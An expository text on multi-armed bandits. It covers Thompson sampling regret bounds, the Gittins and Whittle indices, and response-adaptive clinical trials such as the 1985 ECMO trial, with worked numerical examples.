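Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, bound the algorithm's Bayesian regret by comparing the regret of each round with the information that the player gains from it. They measure the player's uncertainty about which arm is best by the entropy

H = −Σ q(a) ln q(a),

where q(a) is the probability that arm a is best. Entropy is zero if the player is certain and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all K arms are equally likely to be best. For the two treatments it starts at ln 2, or 0.693, and after the first six patients it is 0.598. The information gain of a round is the expected fall in this entropy, and

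information ratio = (expected regret of the round)² / (information gain of the round).

For the seventh patient, the better treatment has an expected success rate of 0.718, whichever treatment it turns out to be. The treatment Thompson sampling chooses has an expected success rate of 0.619, so the expected regret is 0.099. The entropy falls by 0.022 on average, and the ratio is 0.44.

Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. The expected regret of a round is then at most the square root of Γ times its information gain. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the gains of all rounds together are at most the initial entropy H. Because of the square root, total regret is largest when the gains are spread evenly, with H/T in each round. This gives

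Bayesian regret ≤ T · √(Γ · H/T) = √(Γ · H · T).

It remains to find Γ, and here Russo and Van Roy use the fact that Thompson sampling plays each arm exactly as often as that arm is likely to be best. This lets them write the expected regret of a round as

Σ q(a) · (mean reward of a if a is best − mean reward of a overall).

Regret is therefore large only if the news that an arm is best would greatly raise the player's estimate of its reward. But in that case the arm's rewards are also good evidence of whether it is the best, so the player learns a lot by playing it. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality makes this precise: for rewards between 0 and 1, the square of a difference in means is at most half the corresponding Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ratio is then at most K/2, and

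Bayesian regret ≤ √(½ · K · H · T).

For two treatments and 1,000 patients, the regret bound is 26 with uniform priors. If the prior gives A a 95% probability of being better, the bound is 14. Russo and Van Roy believe theirs was the first regret bound for any algorithm to depend on how uncertain the player is about which arm is best.

Their method also covers problems where trying one arm gives information about others. If mean rewards are linear in d known features, the ratio is at most d/2, however many arms there are. With 20 drug combinations, three features and 1,000 patients, the bound falls from 173 to 67.

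Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, had already shown that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most 14√(KT) for every prior, and that under some priors no algorithm can get below √(KT)/20. The best possible rate across all priors is therefore √(KT), up to a constant factor. Russo and Van Roy's bound is nearly always smaller than 14√(KT), since √(½H) can exceed 14 only with more than 10¹⁷⁰ arms.

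### Guarantees without a true prior

A doctor with no good grounds for choosing a particular prior can still run Thompson sampling with a uniform prior on each treatment's success rate. We can then assess the algorithm by its pseudo-regret, treating the success rates as fixed.

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved the first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling, nearly 80 years after Thompson's article. For two arms their bound is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. The second term doesn't grow with T but can be large. Ignoring constants, with a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, it is 1,000, while the logarithmic term is 92. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, gave the first finite-time analysis to match the Lai–Robbins rate for success-or-failure rewards. Later that year Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further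 Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that regret is at most (1+ε) · ln T times the Lai–Robbins sum, plus a term of order K/ε², for any ε between 0 and 1. The same paper contains the worst-case bound of order √(KT ln T).

UCB1's proof depends on the best arm's index almost never falling below its true mean. Here, a random draw for the best arm is often below its mean, so Agrawal and Goyal use a different argument. They choose a threshold between the success rates of the best arm and a worse one. Once the player has tried the worse arm about ln T/kl times, its draws rarely exceed the threshold. After that, the algorithm seldom picks the worse arm unless the best arm's draw is also below the threshold.

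Let p be the probability that the best arm's draw is above the threshold. Agrawal and Goyal show that the probability of picking the worse arm while its draw is below the threshold is at most (1−p)/p times the probability of picking the best arm. So if the algorithm keeps picking the worse arm in this way, it must also be picking the best arm at a comparable rate. Each play of the best arm narrows that arm's posterior, and (1−p)/p then shrinks exponentially fast, so the number of extra mistakes doesn't grow with T.

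These guarantees hold even if the prior is wrong, so for ordinary stochastic bandits they are comparable to UCB's. They do require independent rewards with fixed means, and Thompson sampling can fail badly when payoffs shift during the run. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the player tosses a coin whose probability of heads equals the reward, then updates the beta distribution with the result.

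### At most twice the mistakes of any other policy

All of these bounds compare the player with someone who knows the best arm from the start. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, July 2026) compares Thompson sampling with policies that also have to learn. A mistake is a round in which the player picks any arm other than the best. Averaged over the prior, Thompson sampling's expected number of mistakes is at most twice that of any other policy, over any horizon. Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two arms. An early version of the AI model GPT-5.6 found the general proof.

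The theorem requires that the arms are independent under the prior and that each arm changes only when the player picks it. It is as if each treatment had a hidden list of results, and each new patient on that treatment revealed the next entry. The entries can depend on one another in any way, so a treatment may work less well each time the doctor uses it. But the theorem doesn't cover two chemically similar drugs, or a disease that becomes resistant with time whether or not anyone uses the treatment. It does extend to discounting, where later mistakes count for less than earlier ones.

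Sellke and Valiant argue by induction on the number of rounds left. Thompson sampling's probability of a mistake in the next round is 1 − Σ q(a)², which is 41% for the seventh patient. Now consider the best possible policy with n+1 rounds left. The key inequality states that its expected number of mistakes is at least the sum of two quantities:

- half of 1 − Σ q(a)²;
- the fewest mistakes possible over n rounds, after a free look at one result from an arm picked as Thompson sampling would pick it.

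Over n+1 rounds, Thompson sampling's total number of mistakes is the full 1 − Σ q(a)² plus its mistakes over the n rounds after the same observation. So if it makes at most twice the minimum number of mistakes over n rounds, the same is true for n+1.

The proof of the inequality uses two complete sets of hidden lists drawn from the posterior. A policy is run on one set, and then the lists of all arms it never tried are exchanged between the two sets. The policy has seen nothing from those arms, so it behaves exactly as before, and the exchanged pair of sets is just as probable as the original pair. Suppose the policy found the best arm in its own set, but the other set contained a still better arm that the policy never tried. After the exchange, that arm is in the policy's own set and the policy has missed it, so for each such success there is an equally probable failure. The one half in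 the inequality arises because, when the two sets have different best arms, the better of the two is in the other set half of the time.

The factor of two can't be improved, as an example with one patient shows. Suppose A is known to cure half of all patients, while B cures 51% with probability 0.1 and nobody with probability 0.9. Giving A is a mistake with probability 0.1. Thompson sampling gives B with probability 0.1, so it is wrong with probability 0.18 (0.09 for giving A when B is better and 0.09 for giving B when A is better). If the probability that B is better were 0.01, the error probabilities would be 0.01 and 0.0198. The ratio approaches two as the probability that B is better approaches zero.

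The same example shows that counting mistakes is different from measuring regret. Giving A risks losing only the difference between 51% and 50%, so its expected regret is 0.001. Thompson sampling has an expected regret of about 0.046, 46 times higher, because its mistakes include giving a patient a useless treatment. It accounts for how likely an arm is to be best, but not for how much the player would lose if it isn't. A single patient is an extreme case, since the doctor can't use anything learned from the result, but it is enough to rule out a general factor-of-two bound on regret.

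### Simulations, advertisements and delayed feedback

Russo and Van Roy attribute the revival of interest in Thompson sampling to two empirical studies, one of them Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). Chapelle and Li first simulated 10 or 100 arms whose pulls either succeeded or failed. The best arm succeeded half of the time, and the others succeeded 2 or 10 percentage points less often. Over 100 runs of each setting, Thompson sampling with uniform priors had lower regret than UCB, and its regret grew in the long run at close to the Lai–Robbins rate. They used a UCB variant with a tight confidence bound, which did better than the original UCB1 bound. Thompson sampling also kept its advantage when the best arm succeeded 10% of the time and the rest 8%, even though a uniform prior describes such arms poorly.

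They then tested what happens when results arrive in batches. The simulation had ten items, and a new item replaced one of them about every 1,000 rounds. The algorithms ran for a million rounds and received feedback only at fixed intervals.

| Rounds between updates | Regret of UCB | Regret of Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 25,662 | 9,049 | 2.84 |
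| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

UCB is deterministic, so it keeps picking the same item until the next update. Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw each time, which spreads its choices over all the items that might be best. Picking items at random would lose roughly 250,000 in this simulation, so with the longest delay UCB is hardly better than chance. That delay also raises Thompson sampling's regret to more than six times its original level.

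The advertising experiment was more realistic. Chapelle and Li used real web pages, real users and 66,373 real advertisements, but generated the clicks from a model so that they knew the true click rates. About 13,000 page views arrived each hour, each with an average of 1,364 eligible advertisements, and the algorithms updated their estimates at the end of the hour. Over four days, the regret in click rate was 3.81% for standard Thompson sampling, 4.14% for LinUCB at its best setting, 5.00% for always showing the advertisement with the highest estimate, and 31.95% for random choice. Nearly all the improvement over random choice therefore came from exploitation. Chapelle and Li suggest this may be because the constant change of users and pages produces some exploration by itself.

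Halving the width of the posterior lowered the regret slightly further, to 3.72%. In the simulations, too, a narrower posterior often reduced average regret over moderate horizons, but some runs had very large regret. Fan and Glynn similarly found that less exploration in KL-UCB made very large regret more likely.

The last test used 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page from June 2009, when the site showed those visitors articles at random. UCB did well when updates came every ten minutes and much worse when they came every hour. At the one-hour delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the alternatives. These results are a good reason to use Thompson sampling wherever feedback is slow, as it usually is in medicine, although real trials have further requirements that a click-rate experiment doesn't test.

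### Wrong priors

A beta prior works like a group of earlier patients. For example, Beta(31, 71) is the belief a doctor would hold after starting from a uniform prior and seeing 30 cures in 100 patients. If those patients are imaginary and the treatment really cures 70%, it takes about 100 real patients to raise the posterior mean to one half. Thompson sampling prolongs the error because it seldom uses a treatment that looks bad.

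Liu and Li analyse this effect in a simple case. Treatment A cures half of all patients, and B's success rate is either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. The higher rate is correct, but the prior gives it only a small probability p. Thompson sampling therefore gives B with probability p at first, and patients on A provide no evidence about B. If Δ is 0.05 and p is 1%, it takes about 230 patients on B, with average luck, to make the two rates equally likely. Since only one patient in 100 gets B at the start, the wrong belief typically lasts for thousands of patients.

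For two arms and two hypotheses, where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, Liu and Li prove that regret is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. Their upper bounds assume that no single result can change the odds by more than a fixed factor. Matching examples show that neither rate can be improved in the worst case. If p falls from 10% to 0.1%, worst-case regret rises tenfold.

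The proof uses the fact that the expected value of 1/pₜ stays constant, where pₜ is the player's posterior probability for the true hypothesis in round t. It follows that pₜ has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. Bad luck therefore rarely makes a wrong prior much worse, and most of the loss comes from learning slowly.

Liu and Li also ran simulations with a gap of 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, averaging 2,000 runs for each prior. With p between 0.1% and 10%, regret increased almost linearly with √(1/p) for both two and five hypotheses. Regret has to level off for still smaller p, because it can't exceed 500 with a gap of 0.05 over 10,000 rounds.

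This is consistent with the guarantees for uniform priors. A uniform prior gives every arm a reasonable chance of being best, so the algorithm starts by trying them all. A confident prior leads to lower regret if it is right and much higher regret if it is wrong, so a doctor has good reason to use a vaguer prior than the evidence seems to justify.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider a milder problem, in which the algorithm's prior is slightly different from the true one. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest disagreement between the two priors about the probability of any event. Compared with using the true prior, the expected loss of reward is at most

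2 · T² · (distance between the priors) · (largest possible difference between mean rewards).

One factor of T appears because the wrong prior can change the player's choice in any round. On average, the two posteriors are at most twice as far apart as the priors, so the probability that the two versions of the algorithm ever act differently is at most 2T times the distance between the priors. The other factor appears because the player may lose reward in every round after the two versions first act differently.

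With a distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 2 for ten rounds but 200 for 100 rounds, which is more than the player could lose. The result is therefore useful only for short horizons, such as when a news site can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the T² factor is unavoidable for some priors with many more arms than rounds, though they hope better bounds are possible for particular families of priors.

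One of their experiments shows that even a correct prior may not be enough. It had 20 arms, ten rounds and 16 possible situations, each with a different best arm. The remaining four arms were never the best, but their rewards could quickly reveal which situation the player was in. Thompson sampling never plays an arm that has no chance of being best, so it never used those four. The correct prior gave four of the situations a combined probability of 90%, so Thompson sampling usually began with the best arm for one of them. With the same prior, an algorithm called the knowledge gradient, which accounts for how much the next result would improve the following choice, nearly always began with an informative arm. It earned much more than Thompson sampling did with any prior.

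## A known option against an unknown one (the Gittins index)

Thompson sampling uses the prior to choose an arm, but it doesn't calculate how much the next result could improve later choices. The policy that earns the most for a given prior must account for this. In the simplest case, only one arm is unknown. Each round, a player either takes a sure payment λ or plays an arm that pays 1 or 0 and whose success rate has a uniform prior. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, which is equivalent to a 10% chance that the game ends after each round. A payment of 1 in every round is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

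If λ is 0.4, the player should try the arm, because its mean of 0.5 is higher. If λ is 0.9, the player should take the money. The arm's Gittins index, named after John Gittins, is the payment at which the two options are equally good.

### Computing the index

Once the player prefers the sure payment, they should take it forever, because it reveals nothing about the arm and the next round presents the same choice. The player therefore only needs a rule for when to give up on the arm. Each rule has a break-even payment:

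(expected discounted reward before giving up) / (expected discounted number of plays before giving up).

The index is the highest break-even payment of any rule that plays the arm at least once.

| Rule for giving up | Break-even payment |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.500 |
| After the first play if it fails, otherwise never | 0.636 |
| At the first failure | 0.677 |
| The best possible rule | 0.703 |

The last figure is from a table in Weber's lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*. Part of that table follows, for a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9.

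| Failures so far | 0 successes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .7029 | .8001 | .8452 | .8723 | .8905 | .9039 |
| 1 | .5001 | .6346 | .7072 | .7539 | .7869 | .8115 |
| 2 | .3796 | .5163 | .6010 | .6579 | .6996 | .7318 |

The best rule is to give up on the unknown option when the index falls below its starting value of 0.7029. A player who could take a sure payment of that size instead should therefore keep playing after a first failure only if there have been at least two successes, and after a second only if there have been at least five.

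Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, finds such values by repeated guessing. For each guessed λ, the program works backwards from a distant round to see whether the arm is worth trying, then raises or lowers the guess. Two easier problems provide the initial limits on the index. The lower limit is 0.636, the break-even payment if the player can learn only from the first play (second row of the first table), and the upper limit is 0.760, the break-even payment if the first play revealed the exact success rate.

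### The value of information

A player who had to make one permanent choice would accept any sure payment above 0.5. The extra 0.203 in the index is the value of being able to learn about the arm and then switch. The player can keep playing the arm if it turns out well, or leave after a few rounds of small losses if it doesn't.

This extra value shrinks as results accumulate, because each new result changes the player's mind less. After one success and one failure the mean is still 0.5, but the index is down to 0.635. After seven of each, it is 0.545. An arm with a lower mean can therefore have a higher index. In Weber's example, one drug has had one success and two failures, for a posterior mean of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. Another has had five successes and six failures, for a mean of 0.46 and an index of 0.5156. The player should try the first drug next. (The slides print the means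 as 3/7 and 7/15, which don't match the table.)

Information is worth more to a patient player. With a discount factor of 0.99, even the rule of giving up at the first failure has a break-even payment of 0.79. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) cites Frank Kelly's result that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the best policy approaches playing the arm with the fewest failures and breaking ties in favour of the arm with the most successes.

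### Gittins's theorem

With several unknown arms, a player maximizes expected discounted reward by always playing the arm with the highest index. This is Gittins's theorem, which he first published with D. M. Jones in 1974. For the two treatments in the previous section, the indices are 0.754 for A (three cures, one failure) and 0.635 for B (one cure, one failure), so the next patient gets A. Thompson sampling would give that patient B with probability 29%.

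The result surprised people. Weber retells Peter Whittle's story about an eminent researcher who was asked what he would say if told that someone had solved the bandit problem. He replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

The theorem applies to Markovian arms, including arms with an unknown success rate, whose state is the posterior. Once the prior is known, finding the best policy therefore requires only computation, but the number of joint states makes that computation difficult. If each of five arms can be in 5,151 states, there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joint states. Gittins's theorem replaces the joint calculation with a separate one for each arm. If the arms share a prior, one table of index values is enough for any number of them, as *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) points out.

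An arm's state can also have nothing to do with learning. *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013) gives the example of two jobs, one paying 9 after five rounds of work and the other paying 6 after two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted reward per discounted round is 1.44 for the first job and 2.84 for the second. Doing the second job first earns a discounted total of 10.18, compared with 9.09 in the other order.

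### A proof using casino fees

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, gave an intuitive proof of the theorem. If a casino charged a fixed fee for each play, an arm's index would be the highest fee at which a player who could stop at any time would be willing to start playing it.

The casino initially charges a fee to play each arm equal to the arm's index. If the index later falls below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, but it never raises a fee. With a uniform prior, the fee starts at 0.703 and drops to 0.500 if the first play fails. If the first play succeeds, the index rises to 0.800 while the fee stays at 0.703, so the player should continue because the arm is now worth more than its fee.

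The proof combines three facts:

1. No policy makes an expected profit, because the casino sets the fees so that a player can at best break even on each arm.
2. Always playing the arm with the highest index breaks even, because the player never leaves an arm while it is a bargain.
3. The same policy pays the largest possible discounted total in fees. Each arm's fees can only fall, and they depend only on that arm's own results. The total is therefore largest if the player always pays the highest fee on offer. With fees of 10, 10, 9, 5 on one arm and 20, 15, 7, 4 on the other, the best order is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4.

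By the first fact, no policy can earn more than it pays in fees. The index policy earns exactly what it pays, and no other policy pays more, so no other policy can earn more.

### What breaks without each condition

When the player leaves an arm for a while, geometric discounting multiplies all its future rewards by the same factor, so the best plan for that arm doesn't change. With a fixed horizon, however, a pause leaves the player fewer rounds in which to benefit from learning.

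Suppose there are two rounds of equal weight. Arm A either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. Arm B has a success rate of ½ with probability 5/7 and always succeeds with probability 2/7. The table shows the expected total reward for each first choice if the second choice is optimal.

| First choice | Only A and B available | With a third arm that surely pays 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
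| A | 1.321 | 1.325 |
| B | 1.286 | 1.339 |
| The sure arm | – | 1.300 |

Adding the sure arm changes the better first choice from A to B, because it gives the player a much better fallback after a failure on B than anything they had before. No index that scores each arm separately can produce this reversal.

Using an index with a fixed horizon may lose little in practice. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example in which the index strategy chooses the second arm once that arm's prior mean exceeds about 0.082, while the optimal threshold is about 0.116. In the paper's experiments with two arms and short horizons, the index strategy and the optimal policy behaved almost identically.

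The Gittins index requires **independent arms**. Two chemically similar drugs are not independent, because a result for one also changes the index of the other. An arm can also be worth playing only for what it reveals about other arms, like the four informative arms in the experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues. The Gittins index omits this value because it is calculated for each arm separately.

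**Frozen arms.** The casino argument assumes that an arm's next fee stays the same until the player returns to it. If the arm can change while the player is away, the player may have reason to play it now, before it gets worse, or to leave it until it improves.

### Restless arms and Whittle's index

Arms are restless if they change even when nobody plays them. Suppose a firm has 100 machines and can service ten of them each day. The other 90 continue to wear, at rates that depend on their condition. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that finding the best policy for restless arms is PSPACE-hard in general, even when all the probabilities are known. This makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient general method would imply that P = NP.

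Whittle proposed an approximate solution in 1988. He relaxed the problem so that the firm needs to service ten machines a day only on average. The relaxed problem can be split into a separate problem for each machine if the firm receives a subsidy for every machine it leaves alone. A machine's Whittle index is the subsidy at which servicing it and leaving it alone are equally good. Each day, the firm services the ten machines with the highest indices. If the arms stay frozen when not in use, the Whittle index is the same as the Gittins index.

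The index makes sense only if raising the subsidy never causes the firm to start servicing a machine it would otherwise have left alone. This condition is called indexability, and some restless arms violate it. Weber and Gideon Weiss showed in 1990 that if indexability and a further technical condition hold, the policy's average reward per machine approaches the optimum as the numbers of machines and daily services grow in proportion.

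A fixed horizon also makes arms restless, because the number of rounds left is part of every arm's state and falls whichever arm the player picks. Edwards notes that Whittle indices for this case are only slightly harder to compute than Gittins indices, although they need a separate table for each number of remaining rounds. In most of the simulated trials in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017), the Whittle index performed almost identically to a Gittins index with a suitably chosen discount factor. Both indices need known transition probabilities, so they don't help a seller whose demand drifts in an unknown way.

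### Settling on the worse arm

Suppose the sure payment is 0.6 and, as before, the unknown arm has a uniform prior and the discount factor is 0.9. The arm's index of 0.703 is higher than 0.6, so the player tries it. If the first play fails, the index drops to 0.500 and the player takes the sure payment forever, even though there is still a 16% probability that the arm's success rate is above 0.6.

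Chakravorty and Mahajan cite Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai's proof of incomplete learning: the index policy eventually plays one arm forever, and with positive probability this arm isn't the best one.

This is not a mistake for a player who discounts. After the failure, the arm's mean is 1/3, so another try lowers the expected reward in the current round by 0.27. Even if that try revealed the exact success rate, the expected discounted gain in all later rounds would be only 0.19. The player would therefore lose on average by trying the arm again, despite knowing that it may be better.

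The same behaviour does very poorly when judged by regret over a long horizon. If the arm's true success rate is 0.9, the player has a 10% chance of giving up on it after one play and then losing 0.3 per round. Expected regret over T rounds is therefore at least about 0.03T, or 300 over 10,000 rounds, while UCB1 and Thompson sampling have logarithmic regret on such a problem. The two assessments differ because regret counts every round equally, while a discount factor of 0.9 gives all the rounds after the first 50 only about half a percent of the total weight.

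### Why the index is less common in practice

Edwards blames the index's limited use largely on its reputation for being hard to compute, and shows that the difficulty is exaggerated for simple arms. A table of 5,151 states for success-or-failure rewards, accurate to 0.0001, took just over four minutes to compute on one processor. Discount factors close to 1 need more computation. For a uniform prior, looking 60 plays ahead gives an error in the index of 0.0001 with a discount factor of 0.9, but 0.028 with a factor of 0.99.

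The theorem's conditions seem a more serious obstacle. A website's owner usually cares about total sign-ups over months, so there is no natural discount factor. The arms may share features, and results may arrive in batches. The index policy is deterministic apart from ties, so it would give everyone in a batch the same arm, as UCB does. Thompson sampling needs only random draws from a posterior and can run in all these settings, though not optimally. It also keeps trying an arm after early bad luck, which matters if the prior is wrong. The index is a better choice for a player with independent arms, a prior they trust and a reason to discount.

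Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, argue that the index is also useful as a design principle where it isn't optimal, because comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent sure one still makes sense. They begin with a search problem called Pandora's box, where the index is optimal without discounting. A player has already found a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two more boxes, but may keep only one prize. The first box contains 14 with probability ½, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty.

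A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. It is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so the player opens the second box first, and the first only if the second is empty. This earns 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 in the opposite order, although the first box would be better if the player could open only one more, with an expected net gain of 1 against 0.6. Scully and Terenin apply the same calculation to Bayesian optimization, the search for the best setting of an expensive process. The possible settings are not independent, so the index is no longer optimal, but it still performs well in experiments.

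## Clinical trials that shift patients towards the better treatment

Clinical trials inspired the first work on bandits, but trial designers have used little of the resulting theory, according to Villar, Bowden and Wason's *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*. Most trials randomise patients in fixed proportions, often half to each treatment. In response-adaptive randomisation, the proportions depend on how earlier patients did, so more of the later patients get the treatment that has worked better so far. Thompson sampling is one way to do this. A simpler rule became notorious after a 1980s trial in newborn babies.

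### The 1985 ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) does the work of the lungs outside the body: a machine draws the patient's blood, adds oxygen and returns it. Doctors at the University of Michigan wanted to test it on newborns with severe respiratory failure, who by their estimate had at least an 80% chance of dying on a ventilator. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, explain that they felt compelled to run a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from every other baby. They chose a rule called randomised play-the-winner:

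1. An urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
2. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball at random, assign that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

Randomisation would stop once they had added ten balls of one kind.

The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, so the urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight draws were all for ECMO, and all eight babies survived. That ended the randomisation, and two more babies then got ECMO and survived. In total, 11 babies got ECMO and all survived, while only one got conventional treatment.

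This rule was quite likely to produce such a lopsided split. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment never does, every outcome adds an ECMO ball, and the probability that at most one of ten babies gets conventional treatment is 36%. Starting with three balls of each kind would have lowered it to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

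They nevertheless concluded that the trial proved ECMO was the better treatment, and put the probability of this at 1.0. To calculate it, they assumed that 90% of such babies die on conventional treatment, which a trial with one control baby could hardly test. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, lists the objections. The control baby was the most severely ill in the study, and the Michigan team had published no data on the earlier patients they used to estimate mortality. Another hospital reported at the same time that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition had survived on a modified form of ventilation.

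### Later ECMO trials

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals began a second trial in 1986. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 babies with severe disease had died on conventional treatment at these hospitals. The researchers randomised babies equally between conventional treatment and ECMO until four had died in either group, then gave all later babies the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

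The randomised part alone was not quite conclusive. If the treatments were equally good, all four deaths would fall in the conventional group 5.4% of the time. Six of the ten patients on conventional treatment survived, a much higher rate than two out of 13. Although the numbers are small, this difference suggests that the Michigan team was wrong to rely on past death rates. According to Ware, the entry criteria of the two trials were almost equivalent.

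The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) used fixed randomisation with 185 babies. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a later review of four trials, which found that 77% of babies survived with ECMO and 44% without it. Bartlett's team was therefore right about ECMO, although conventional treatment was much better than they had assumed.

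The controversy discouraged later use of the method. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that researchers hardly used it in trials for the next 20 years. One exception was a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which also used the urn rule but began with balanced allocation to avoid another extreme split.

### Earning reward and identifying the best arm

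Regret measures only the outcomes of patients in the trial. A trial also has to establish which treatment is better, so that later patients benefit. In the bandit literature this second aim is called best-arm identification, and it favours a different allocation of patients.

Suppose treatment A cures 57% of patients and B cures 43%. A trial with 200 patients on each has 81% power, meaning an 81% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Suppose instead that the trial splits the first 200 patients equally between the treatments, then gives 90% of the other 200 whichever treatment is ahead. On average, about 276 patients get A, and the trial cures 11 more people. But if the analysis gives both halves equal weight, power falls to 62%, because the second half has only 20 patients on one of the treatments and the uncertainty about the difference depends mostly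 on the smaller group.

The adaptive trial would need about 625 patients to restore the power to 81%. About 190 of them would get the worse treatment, hardly fewer than the 200 in the equal trial.

The conflict is worse for algorithms that minimize regret over a long horizon. At the Lai–Robbins rate, only about 230 of 10,000 patients would get B, and the trial would provide roughly as much information about the difference between treatments as one with 910 patients in equal groups. With so few patients on B, the chance of recommending the wrong treatment falls only as a power of T, rather than exponentially as it does with equal groups. Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos and Gilles Stoltz showed in 2009 that this trade-off is unavoidable.

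Daniel Russo's top-two Thompson sampling is designed to identify the best arm. It picks an arm by Thompson sampling, then half of the time replaces it with another, repeating the draws until a different arm comes first. With two arms, each therefore gets half of the patients on average. With many arms, the algorithm concentrates on the leading candidates and assigns few patients to treatments that are clearly worse. Adaptation can therefore help with identification too, but mainly when there are several treatments.

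### Estimates that are too low for abandoned treatments

Adaptive allocation also biases the simplest estimate of a treatment's success rate, the proportion of its patients who recovered. Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients. A trial gives it to ten people, abandons it if fewer than five recover, and otherwise gives it to 90 more. The trial abandons it 38% of the time, and in those cases the average estimate is 34%. When the trial continues, the average is 51%. The average over all trials is 44%, below the true rate of 50%.

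The bias arises because a treatment that does badly by chance at the start gets no more patients, so its estimate stays too low, while one that does well by chance gets 90 more, which bring its estimate closer to the true value. UCB and Thompson sampling tend to produce the same bias, since they also collect less data on an arm after poor results. A reader who compares the winning treatment with an abandoned one will therefore tend to overestimate the difference.

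### A time trend that reverses the result

The bias occurs even if every patient has the same chance of recovery. If patients or their care change during the trial, the stochastic assumption fails, and the consequences can be much worse.

In the next example, treatment A is ten percentage points better than B throughout, but the later patients are sicker. The two groups are equal in size in the first period, and A does better, so 90% of patients in the second period receive A. Thompson sampling would do much the same, since the first period's results make it about 93% probable that A is better.

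| | Cured on A | Cured on B |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 70 of 100 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Second period | 72 of 180 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Whole trial | 142 of 280 (51%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |

Treatment B has the higher cure rate overall because most of its patients enrolled when recovery was more likely. The allocation rule assigned patients correctly, and no unusual luck was involved.

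A trend can also make two equally good treatments look different. Suppose both cure 40% of patients in the first period and 60% in the second, and the trial again gives 90% of later patients whichever treatment was ahead. A test that ignores the periods then finds a significant difference in about two trials out of three, compared with about one in 20 if the cure rate were constant. This happens because the treatment that is slightly ahead by chance after the first period gets most of the healthier patients in the second, which widens its lead.

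### Remedies and their costs

**Comparing patients within each period** gives the correct difference of ten points both times in the table. The estimate is less precise, because the 200 patients in the second period provide only as much information about the difference as 76 patients in equal groups. The method also needs a few long periods. If the allocation probabilities change after every patient, each period contains only one patient, and the statistician has to model the trend instead.

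In a re-randomisation test, the statistician keeps every patient's outcome and place in the queue fixed, then calculates how often the allocation rule alone would have produced a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose that, of the first ten babies in the Michigan trial, one would have died on either treatment and the other nine would have survived on either. The probability that the urn would give conventional treatment to that one baby and ECMO to all the others is ½ · ⅓ · 3/11, or 4.5%. An ordinary exact test, which treats each of the ten babies as equally likely to have been the control, gives 10%. Re-randomisation remains valid under time trends, but the trial may have less power than one with fixed randomisation.

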